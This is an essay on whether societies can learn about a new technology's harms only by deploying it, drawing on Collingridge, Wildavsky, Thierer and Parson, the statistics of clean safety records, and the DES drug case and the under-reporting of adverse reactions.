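# Learning by trial and error about the consequences of transformative technology

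## The claim and the dilemma behind it

Governing technology by trial and error means introducing a technology, watching for harm and correcting course afterwards. Much environmental and safety regulation developed this way. The legal scholar Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, that people bought polluting cars by the million and governments began to clean up the exhaust only later. The alternative is anticipation, which means identifying a possible harm and acting on it before it occurs. Scholars have argued for half a century about how far each approach can go. Some people take the extreme position that a society finds out what a powerful technology does only by using it and suffering the harms.

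That view tends to run together three claims of very different strength.

People learn something about a technology's consequences by using it. Hardly anyone disputes this modest claim. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that people can get much important knowledge only by trying things out. The sociologist James Short attacks much else in Wildavsky's thinking in his review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), but he does not dispute this point.

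The comparative claim is that people learn more, or more dependably, from use than from foresight. Herbert Simon, a theorist of human decision-making, made this claim in 1968, in a passage that Wildavsky (1979) quotes in *Trial Without Error*. Simon granted that learning from experience is costly, but said that trying to anticipate experience through research and analysis is costly too, and "frequently much less reliable". Because the claim is about what usually happens, it can be right in general and still be wrong about a particular technology. For example, people can find out roughly what load will collapse a bridge without collapsing one.

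The exclusive claim is that use is the only way to learn. "Without error there is no learning," Wildavsky wrote in the same letter, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The economist Joshua Gans has made a similar but narrower argument about artificial intelligence. As Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises it, nobody can easily assess the costs of misinformation, the disruption of schooling or the loss of jobs without putting AI on a real market. Both men qualify the claim. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it, and Gans's conclusion depends on whether anyone can withdraw or repair the technology afterwards.

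The exclusive claim is still the one that needs testing, because so much policy would follow from it. The modest claim is compatible with any amount of caution. But if use is the only way to learn, a pause in deployment produces no knowledge about harm, and any rule written in advance is a guess.

The strength of the exclusive claim depends on what counts as experience. If experience includes everything anyone has ever observed, including the toxicology of related chemicals and the physics of combustion, the claim is close to a truism. It is also no objection to foresight, since forecasters work from that same record. The claim is substantive only if it is about experience with the technology itself, in ordinary use, on a scale at which people get hurt. That version is easy to refute with a single harm that somebody correctly identified from theory, a laboratory test or an analogy before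 it had happened to anyone. Its defenders would then have to argue that the harms that matter most are never identified this way, which is a more interesting claim and a harder one to settle.

### Some terms

Trial and error depends on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harm. A society with plenty of money, spare capacity and alternative technologies can survive errors that would ruin a poorer or more uniform one.

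The precautionary principle is the rule that a government may take protective action before anyone has proved harm. It is narrower than anticipation, which also covers acting ahead of a danger that everyone already acknowledges. Gans, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, narrows it further, describing it as a call to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

Latency is the time between exposure to a technology and the appearance of its harm. It matters most when adoption is quick. If a product's users double every year and its harm takes ten years to appear, then by the time the first users fall ill, about a thousand times as many people have taken it up, and most of their illness is still to come. Parson thinks such delays are typical. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to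 be late, diffuse and shared.

Irreversibility has two senses that are easy to confuse. A harm is irreversible if no later action can undo it, as with a death or an extinct species. A deployment is irreversible if nobody can withdraw the technology, as with a published recipe. A deployment can be reversible even when its harms are not. For example, a regulator can ban a drug overnight, but the ban can't undo the injuries the drug has already caused.

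### The dilemma of control

The standard explanation of why timing is so awkward comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He called it the dilemma of control.

At the start, a technology exists as a few prototypes and some expectations. Its effects on society depend on which products firms build from it, who buys them, and how people and institutions rearrange their lives around them, and none of this has happened yet. Changing the technology would be easy at this stage, but nobody has strong enough evidence of harm to justify the change. As the technology spreads, evidence accumulates, but people also build factories, learn skills, form habits, develop other technologies that depend on it, and come to rely on it for income. By the time the harm is clear, Collingridge writes, "control has become costly and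 slow".

Lock-in is the state at the end of that sequence, in which investment, habits and interests make a technology hard to alter or withdraw. Collingridge called it entrenchment. The car is the usual example. In July 1908 the House of Lords discussed a Royal Commission's finding that motor traffic was raising a damaging amount of dust. Hansard (1908), the record of the debate, lists three remedies: altering the structure of the car, treating the roads, and regulating speed. People had therefore noticed a harm while cars were still few, but it was not the largest one. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust until the 1950s, and by then whole cities had grown up on the assumption that residents would drive. Legislators could order cleaner engines but could not realistically remove cars from those cities. *Locked into the car* (2018), published by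 the Australian Council of Learned Academies, gives an account of the same history.

People often cite the dilemma in support of learning by use, but only half of it supports that. If the early effects of a technology are unknowable, someone has to try it to find out. The other half counts against learning by use, because it concerns whether anyone can still act on the lesson once they have learned it. Someone who argues "we can only find out by deploying, so we should deploy and fix what goes wrong" relies on the first half and assumes, despite the second, that the problems will still be fixable.

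Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that little of the dilemma is a law of nature. They identify three assumptions behind it and doubt all of them: that a technology's life divides into an early and a late period, that knowledge arrives only in the late one, and that the power to steer belongs to actors outside the research, such as politicians, and fades with time. For instance, Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" meant, and researchers today often have purposes in mind from the outset, which outsiders can examine long before there is a product. Collingridge himself regarded the dilemma as a problem to work on, not as proof that control is hopeless.

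Readers of the secondary literature could easily miss that. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, examined how his work is used in writing on responsible innovation, a movement to build ethical and public scrutiny into research. They point to ten works that invoke the dilemma and find little engagement with the reasoning around it. Their conclusion rests on an informed reading of one field, and they do not count citations across the wider literature. The habit of brief citation has carried over into writing on AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) states the dilemma in a single sentence and pairs it with the "pacing problem", that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out, flexible regulation and early prediction of possible futures. *If Innovation in AI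 Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), however, adds that Collingridge thought people could overcome the difficulty.

A neglected part of Collingridge's argument, which he called the hedging circle, bears directly on the exclusive claim. His example was electricity planning. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand rises as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. In a sense they have learned from experience, but what they have learned is false. They never find out how a smaller or more varied system would have performed, because experience with one option gives very little information about the options nobody tried.

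Parson takes a related mechanism from work on fisheries by Donald Ludwig and colleagues. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes officials towards the high end of the estimates, and the fleet takes too many fish. This can happen even when the data are good, because some people gain from an optimistic reading.

### Where control has worked

In its strongest form, the dilemma implies that societies never control technological risk adequately. Parson thinks the record since the 1970s plainly refutes this, and he asks what the better-managed risks had in common. He separates knowledge (whether people understand the risk and what would reduce it) from control (whether they have the legal, technical and political means to act). The two are often in tension, though to varying degrees, and he finds three groups of risks in which the tension was mild enough to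 manage.

In the largest group, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A novel engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. As Parson puts it, even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators could therefore work out the likely damage without knowing the technology's commercial future. Politics still delayed controls. Their advocates typically failed in the first attempt or two, then won as the polluting activity grew and engineers showed that cleaner methods were affordable. Parson counts this delayed response as a success, provided the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

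Nuclear power and civil aviation belong to a group of technologies whose risks are less well understood but better controlled. Severe failures are rare and arise from complicated chains of events, so most operators never see one. But the danger comes from a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict safeguards. Engineers could add many layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure each would stop. Parson puts projected radiation deaths among the public at zero for Three Mile Island in 1979 and at roughly zero for Fukushima in 2011, where the evacuation itself killed about fifty people. For Chernobyl in 1986 he gives about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few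 decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst failures are very rare.

His last group is extreme risks from scientific research itself: early experiments in recombining DNA, work to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, and high-energy particle colliders. Knowledge was weakest in this group, but control was unusually strong, because public agencies fund much of the work and can attach conditions or halt it, and because the researchers form small communities that can argue the matter out. Parson admits it is doubtful whether these cases count as good management. The experts may have assessed the risk well, or the assessments may have been a ritual and humanity was lucky.

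Parson drew his groups from reflection on well-known cases and does not present them as a complete classification, but they still pose a problem for the exclusive claim. With familiar pollutants, people could identify the harm from what they already knew about other technologies. With reactors and aircraft, designers protected the public against accidents that had not yet occurred. A defender of trial and error can fairly reply that airlines and reactor operators also learned a great deal from small failures, which they track meticulously. That reply is enough to save the comparative claim, at least for aviation, but not the exclusive one.

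The record of control is worse where scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with smog, acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. The products responsible were already in wide use, so honest scientific doubt mixed with the self-interest of the people selling them. Control has also been hard where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and adolescent behaviour, because nobody can observe the response before it happens. It has been hard, too, where one name covers many loosely related techniques, because any rule may cover too much or too little. Parson put artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in this last category.

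### What makes a technology transformative

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses "transformative" for technologies that promise faster productivity growth across many sectors and bring new risks that society can learn about over time. Such technologies are general in use, fast in growth and hard to reverse, and each of these properties makes mistakes harder to correct. General use means that the harms depend on how millions of people decide to use the technology, and Parson finds that such dependence weakens knowledge of the risk. Fast growth shortens the interval between the first trial and mass exposure, so even a modest delay before harm appears becomes dangerous. Difficulty of reversal means that a lesson may come too late to apply. All three properties are matters of degree. The car eventually had all of them, but it took decades to acquire them,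 which left time for mistakes such as its critics' concern about dust.

The main positions in the dispute differ over which of these difficulties is the worst. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), held that resilience usually protects people better than anticipation does, though Wildavsky and Weiner, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), had allowed that a society in a precarious enough state must anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover. The European Environment Agency, in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), argued for precaution by citing past hazards that governments had been warned about but acted on late. Collingridge thought error unavoidable, so he wanted societies to prefer decisions they can easily correct. Writers on existential risk, among them the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, reply that some errors would destroy civilisation or the human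 species, leaving nobody to correct them.

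## Why a technology's consequences are hard to predict

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general reason to doubt that anyone can foresee what a technology will do to a society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized Marx and others who claimed to have found laws of history and to predict the future from them. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because that would mean knowing something before coming to know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no science of history modeled on physics (McDonough 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*).

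McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who concluded from the science of his day that population growth would soon bring mass starvation. Malthus could not account for what people would later learn about growing food. Marx's predictions had the further problem that a published forecast is itself new knowledge, and people act on it. Factory owners could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

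Popper limited his argument to sweeping prophecies about whole epochs. He allowed that social scientists can sometimes predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Many of the questions regulators ask are conditional in this way. For example, whether workers will fall ill if they breathe a solvent at a given concentration for years depends on human physiology, and future discoveries won't change the answer. The argument is also compatible with rough forecasts about knowledge itself. Someone can predict that engineers will keep making a component cheaper without knowing how they will do it.

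Popper's argument also counts against the assumption that people will be able to fix problems as they arise. If people can't predict the growth of knowledge, they can't be sure of finding a remedy in time.

### Obstacles in practice

A technology's consequences are hard to predict partly because people find uses for it that its makers never thought of. Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist who studied the history of invention, collected examples. *Perpetual Uncertainty*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, lists the telephone, the transistor, the electronic computer and the gas turbine among technologies whose later uses leading scientists and businesspeople failed to anticipate. Rosenberg argued that this happens because inventions usually arrive in a primitive state and may depend on other inventions to succeed. The physicist Charles Townes recalled that Bell Labs' patent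 department at first refused to patent his work on the laser, because light waves had never mattered to communications. By the early 1990s, a fibre-optic cable using laser light could carry nearly 1.5 million conversations.

According to the Stanford News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, Rosenberg thought the future was "obviously not obvious" to contemporaries of most major twentieth-century inventions. But his examples are mostly failures to foresee markets and benefits, so they are evidence about harm only where the harm depends on how people use the technology. Other harms can be predicted without knowing a technology's eventual uses. For example, a physicist who had not foreseen fibre optics could still work out that a strong beam of light can damage an eye.

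Technologies also interact. Short writes that engineers can calculate how often a single part will fail and install a backup, but that the risk may grow in unknown ways when the parts of a complex system are closely coupled or when toxic substances combine. Nobody can test every combination, because even a thousand chemicals make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Some effects appear only at scale, either because they are rare or because they arise only when a technology is widely used. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of turning up even one case. Smog is an effect of the second kind, since it takes a city full of cars to produce it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, treats such uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems and concludes that regulators should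 keep their rules provisional and judge them by their effect on the whole system. The advice is sensible, but the uncertainty is not always permanent. Once chemists had worked out how smog forms, planners could predict it from traffic and sunlight.

Finally, people adapt to rules. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book *Foolproof* for Econlib, points out that regulators who impose safety requirements focus on the intended reduction in risk and overlook how people change their behaviour in response. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which economists call the Peltzman effect. A town that builds a levee may also transfer the flood risk to places downstream. Every new rule has this problem, including one written after a disaster, so it is not much of a reason to prefer late rules to early ones.

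### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

It could be true that prediction is hard and also true that governments should try to prevent harm in advance. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* is the best-known argument that such efforts often make people less safe. His target is "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. The argument goes roughly like this:

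1. Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do.
2. The same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, so a ban that prevents the harm also prevents the benefits.
3. People discover many of the dangers and benefits only by using the technology.
4. A ban on every trial that might go wrong is therefore also a ban on the trials that would reveal dangers and lead to safer designs.
5. Meanwhile, existing hazards go on killing people whom the new technology might have saved, and society accumulates less of the wealth and knowledge it needs to cope with surprises.
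6. So a society is usually safer if it allows many small trials, tolerates some errors and builds up its capacity to recover.

Delaying a technology means forgoing its benefits in the meantime. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and a regulator asks for two more years of tests. During the delay, 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, but nobody will count those deaths as harm done by a technology. The extra tests are worthwhile only if they are likely to prevent more than 2,000 deaths. This is why Wildavsky wanted governments to judge a technology by its net benefit and not by whether it does any harm.

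He also made a broader claim, that richer societies are safer, so anything that slows growth indirectly causes deaths. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Martin Katzman, who reviewed Wildavsky's book for the Cato Journal in 1988, thought the claim was right on average but not necessarily at the margin. Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy, and he suspected that stress, sedentary work, rich food and alcohol offset some of the health benefits of wealth. If Katzman is right, delaying a vaccine still clearly causes deaths, but a rule that slightly slows growth in a rich country may not.

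It is also doubtful that many people want trial without error. Wildavsky attributed the standard to the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they create. Many precautionary rules are weaker. The Econlib article criticises the precautionary rule that San Francisco adopted in 2003, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible threats. That rule does not require anyone to prove that a product is safe. Wildavsky partly answered this objection in his 1979 letter, where he argued that showing that no harm will occur is extremely expensive because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Officials who keep adding questions can turn a mild rule into a prohibitive one, but that is a reason to limit the questions rather than to stop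 asking them altogether.

Short objects to a different step, Wildavsky's inference that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive. Short replies that many of the "new" hazards scientists discover were there all along, and that much of the improvement in health came from these discoveries and from public monitoring, which might not have happened under less active governments. The overall trend therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from free experiment and how much from research and regulation. Short also argues that adding up benefits and harms leaves out fairness, because the people who suffer from an error may not be the people who gain from the trial.

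The argument also depends on errors staying small and separate. Wildavsky wanted the parts of a system to take risks so that the whole could adapt. But he acknowledged that backups and competing suppliers spread a risk only if one can fail without the others. When everyone uses the same design, a flaw in it affects everyone at once.

Wildavsky made more room for anticipation than his slogans suggest. In the book, he accepted it only where people have both a good prediction and a known remedy, and if they had just one, he still leaned towards resilience. The Wildavsky letter of 1979 has a different test, which is to guard against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they occur. The two tests can conflict when a danger is both enormous and poorly understood, because the letter's test would favour prevention and the book's would favour resilience.

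Wildavsky also wrote in the letter that anticipating risk depends on experience or theory, and that if experience is unsafe, "only theory is left". He meant this as a warning, since the evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have happened. But the remark matters for the exclusive claim, because he was conceding that people can learn something about danger from theory before they experience it.

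### Thierer's case for free experimentation

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, drew on *Searching for Safety* to defend "permissionless innovation", the view that governments should allow a new technology unless it is shown to be harmful. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* (2020), he argues that banning things because of hypothetical worst cases also prevents many of the best cases. For instance, fears about killer robots could hold back robotic exoskeletons, which help people with spinal injuries to walk. He also maintains that many, if not most, questions about the alleged dangers of new technologies can be answered only by trial and error in the real world.

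His main evidence for this last point comes from disputes about privacy and online content. The alleged injury is often hurt feelings or a general sense of unease, and people disagree about whether it is an injury. No laboratory could settle that question, because the answer depends partly on what people come to accept as they use the technology. That doesn't mean the same is true of a toxic chemical.

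Thierer makes exceptions for some restraints in advance, which he thinks are easiest to justify when the alleged harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He expects the people who want the restraint to show that the harm is of this kind. They could show this before the technology was in use only if there were some other way to learn about its dangers. So Thierer's position, like Wildavsky's, is best read as a strong version of the comparative claim that people usually learn more about a technology's consequences by using it than by trying to foresee them.

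His recent work on AI has the same structure. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted a "try-first" American philosophy with a "regulate-first" European one, and said that states could police harmful uses of AI after the fact under general laws. But he also wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety and security of the most advanced models. The James Madison Institute's *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026) similarly recommends developing and spreading the technology, correcting proven harms step by step, and then generalising the policies that work. Waiting for proof could delay the correction of harms that take a long time to appear.

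### Does only harm teach?

Even if forecasts of a technology's effects are unreliable, it doesn't follow that a society must suffer a harm to learn about it.

People can learn from using a technology before anyone is hurt, as when a pilot reports a near miss or an engineer finds a crack during an inspection. They can also learn without using the technology at all. Theory can identify a mechanism, as when chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed it. Laboratory tests can show that a substance injures cells or animals. Engineers can simulate the same accident thousands of times, although they will see only the mechanisms they have included in the model. A society can also learn from other people's experience, for example by studying a country that adopted the technology earlier or workers who received unusually high doses. Some people were harmed in those cases,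 but far fewer than if everyone had waited to find out for themselves.

Governments also don't have to wait for reliable forecasts before acting. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) makes this point about scores that estimate how much AI could affect different kinds of work. It uses Marchant and Stevens's (2017) list of four approaches to the risks of emerging technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before the harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. Because the scores forecast poorly, the paper favours resilience, together with plans for several scenarios and clearly identified triggers for each response. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) similarly criticises "predict-then-act" policies for assuming that forecasts are accurate, and recommends policies that still work when their assumptions fail.

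These proposals give uncertainty as much weight as Wildavsky did, but they require a lot of work in advance. A government can set up support for people who lose their jobs without knowing which jobs will disappear, but it has to do so before the jobs are lost. Poor forecasts are a reason to prepare for more than one outcome. Justifying early deployment requires a further argument, such as Gans's, that adoption produces information worth the harm it risks.

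### Four things a society may need to learn

Learning about the harms of a technology can mean at least four things: learning that a harm is possible, how large it is, whether a safeguard works, and whether people will accept control. In their Econlib article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue that successful anticipation requires knowing the nature of the harm, its probability and an effective remedy, which closely match the first three. They think these requirements are often impossible to meet. But the four kinds of learning differ a lot in how much they depend on real use of the technology.

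People can often learn that a technology could cause a particular harm before anyone uses it, from a known mechanism or a worrying laboratory result. The exceptions are harms from uses nobody has thought of or combinations nobody has tested. The bigger difficulty is that someone can imagine a way for almost any technology to hurt people, so a regulator who knows only that a harm is possible doesn't yet know whether it deserves attention.

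The size of a harm is harder to establish in advance because it depends on how many people use the technology, how they use it, and what happens at ordinary levels of exposure. According to the Econlib article, statistical models that extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people can give results that differ by a factor of thousands, and there is no scientific way to choose among them without understanding how the chemical causes cancer. A good estimate often requires real use, but a rare or slow harm can be hard to measure even among millions of users. A regulator can still act without a good estimate if even the lowest plausible figure would justify a cheap precaution.

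Engineers can learn a lot about a safeguard's hardware by crashing a car into a wall or overloading a valve on a test bench. They learn much less this way about how drivers will behave once they feel safer, or how a backup will perform inside a closely coupled system. For that, they need people to use the safeguard under realistic conditions. A drill or a limited trial may be enough, so the test does not have to wait for a disaster.

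Whether people will accept control is probably the hardest of the four to learn in advance. Opinion polls help, but people who support a restriction in a poll may not accept it when they have to give something up. People who agree that there is a problem may also disagree about whether to restrict the technology. Thierer describes how several leading geneticists called in March 2019 for a five-year moratorium on editing the DNA of future children. Many other leading geneticists refused to sign, although scientists agreed that the ethical issues were serious. Public reactions to a technology can be just as hard to foresee. Google learned how consumers would react to its Glass smart spectacles by selling them, without anyone having to be injured. It launched them in 2013 and withdrew them from the consumer market within two years. Thierer thinks the $1,500 price may have been to blame, but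 finds it equally plausible that people were put off by the "creepiness" of a device that critics saw as a threat to privacy.

People who say that societies learn only from disasters often seem to mean this fourth kind of learning. Specialists may have known about a danger for years before an accident persuaded voters and companies to accept the cost of controlling it. In such a case the accident changed what was politically possible, but it was not needed to discover the danger.

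## Detecting harm once a technology is in use

Fruit growers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed damage to their hives. The growers were sceptical, but they needed bees to pollinate their trees, so they paid attention. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were advising growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and growers quickly followed the advice. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, gives this as an early example of learning from error.

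Four things had to happen before anyone could learn from the dead bees. Enough bees had to be exposed to the pesticide for long enough to suffer harm. The harm had to produce a signal unusual enough for people to notice. People had to record the signal, or at least tell each other about it, so that scattered losses added up to a pattern. And someone had to attribute the pattern to its cause, which meant ruling out explanations such as disease. The orchards were an easy case because the bees died quickly, their owners had money at stake, and a test required only a net and a tree. With other technologies, any of these steps can take decades.

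### How much a clean record proves

Suppose people have used a technology n times and nobody has come to harm. If each use carries the same chance of harm, p, and the uses are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that probability at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

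Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of harm per use after n harmless uses. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this result, known as the rule of three, in 1983.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series were so small that they could not rule out a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

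The rule also gives the amount of use needed to reveal a harm. If a harm strikes 1 use in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The risk of accidents that would affect a whole country is often measured per year, so evidence accumulates slowly. Fifty years without an accident are still consistent with a yearly risk of about 3/50, or 6 per cent. At that rate an accident would happen every 17 years on average, and fifty years without one would be unlikely but plausible.

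*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) criticises using the 95 per cent upper bound as a cautious estimate of risk, because it can mislead people who put it into further calculations. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and then updating that with the clean record. For instance, if a new surgical instrument has harmed nobody in 100 operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 per cent. But if very similar instruments injure about one patient in 1,000, the new one's risk is probably much closer to 0.1 per cent. This is a problem for the exclusive claim, since the best reading of a short record depends on knowledge from elsewhere.

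When uses of a technology are not independent, a large number of them can reveal less about harm than the count suggests. Thirty thousand uses in mild weather reveal little about what happens in a frost, and a harm that takes twenty years to develop will not appear within one year, however many times the technology is used.

### Delayed harm and growing use

Suppose that the number of people who have ever used a technology doubles every five years, and that its harm appears 20 years after first use. The number of people exposed doubles four times in those 20 years, growing 16-fold. If the first 10,000 users start to fall ill today, 160,000 people have already used the technology. About 94 per cent of them first used it less than 20 years ago, so they are not yet ill, but withdrawing the technology today will not protect them. If officials take five more years to act, the total reaches 320,000.

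A rare harm makes this worse. If it affects 1 user in 10,000, then 30,000 people must pass the 20-year mark before there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. By then 480,000 people will have been exposed. On average, three of them will have fallen ill and another 45 will do so later. The real numbers would be smaller, because no technology keeps doubling for ever and because delays vary from person to person. This variation usually produces a few early cases, though they are useful only if someone recognises them.

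One example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), the first synthetic oestrogen, created in 1938. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for human use in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. A randomised trial published in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In the 25 years before 1971, an estimated 4.8 million American women took it during pregnancy.

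In 1966 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a very rare cancer, in teenagers and young women. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. As the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and the pathologist Robert Scully collected cases, one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it was connected to the cancer.

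To test the idea, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES in pregnancy, compared with at most one of the 32 others. UChicago Medicine puts the odds of that happening by chance at less than one in 100,000. In 1971, 24 years after approving DES for use in pregnancy, the FDA warned against giving it to pregnant women.

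Herbst's team found the link with eight patients because they worked backwards from the disease. Later research put a DES daughter's risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000, so doctors following daughters from birth would have needed about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The discovery still came too late for women who were already exposed. A registry of these cancers held nearly 500 cases by 1981 and about 700 by 2014. Doctors could have prevented much of this harm without knowing about the cancer, because they had good evidence from 1953 that the drug didn't work.

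### Why common harms are easier to miss

The cancer that revealed the danger of DES was one of the least frequent harms the drug caused. In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011) combined three long-running studies of 4,653 women exposed to DES in the womb and 1,927 unexposed women. They estimated the share of each group that would develop each health problem by age 45, or by 55 for the cancers.

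| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm delivery (women who gave birth) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 35.4 |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | 17.8 |
| Second-trimester loss (women who had been pregnant) | 16.4% | 1.7% | 14.7 |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | no cases | not calculated |

For every exposed woman who developed the clear-cell cancer, well over a hundred had fertility problems caused by the drug. But infertility and premature birth have many causes, so a doctor who sees one more case has no reason to ask what drug the patient's mother took. Clinical studies had found some of these complications by 1980, but researchers had to follow large groups of women for decades to learn how much the drug raised the risk.

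Suppose 100,000 people use a product, and 1,000 of them would develop heart disease in a given year anyway. If the product raises that risk by 5 per cent, it causes 50 extra cases. But the yearly total varies by about 32 in either direction by chance alone (the square root of 1,000), so a total of 1,050 would not alarm anyone. Now suppose the product instead causes five cases of a disease that normally strikes one person in the group every ten years. Doctors are far more likely to notice this harm, even though it affects a tenth as many people. The limb defects caused by thalidomide, a sedative that women took in pregnancy, were conspicuous because such defects are normally rare.

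A larger study reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove differences between users and non-users. If the users are slightly older or smoke slightly more, that alone could produce a 5 per cent difference in heart disease. Such small differences could not plausibly explain the clear-cell cancers, which Hoover and colleagues found were 39 times as frequent among the exposed women as in the general population.

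Four decades after doctors stopped giving DES to pregnant American women, researchers still could not say with confidence whether it had caused breast cancer. If the estimated increase is right, DES caused about 17 extra breast cancers per 1,000 exposed women, compared with one clear-cell cancer. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14 fewer breast cancers to 47 more, and a Dutch study found no significant increase.

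### Recording harm from medicines

Medicine has the most developed system for recording harm after a product goes on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to a regulator, whose staff look for drugs with unusually many reports of a particular kind. The FDA said in 2026 that it had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven separate databases. It said it was moving them into one system.

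Most side effects of drugs are never reported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found that in hospital studies of more serious reactions, a median of 95 per cent went unreported. In studies of particular drugs known to cause particular serious reactions, the figure was 85 per cent.

Recent evidence from Switzerland is similar, even though Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, searched the diagnostic codes of patients admitted to four hospitals and checked the records. From the 200 cases confirmed, they estimated that drug reactions caused roughly 500 admissions a year. Between 2018 and 2022 the same hospitals sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year, including some for reactions that had not caused an admission. So the hospitals were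 reporting fewer than 4 per cent of the cases they were required to report.

That figure probably overstates how much knowledge was lost. More than a quarter of the confirmed cases were poisonings with drugs such as sedatives and opioids, whose dangers doctors already understand. A missing report matters most when the reaction is new. Still, under-reporting means that many more patients must take a drug before a rare harm is detected. If a reaction strikes 1 patient in 10,000 and doctors report only 5 per cent of cases, about 600,000 patients must take the drug to give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, compared with 30,000 if doctors reported every case.

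Health professionals seem to under-report adverse drug reactions more because of ignorance and attitudes than bad faith. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update a 2009 review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what professionals knew and believed about reporting. Time may be less of an obstacle than busy doctors suppose, at least with some help from software. A Swiss team typically needed one minute to screen a case and eight to report it.

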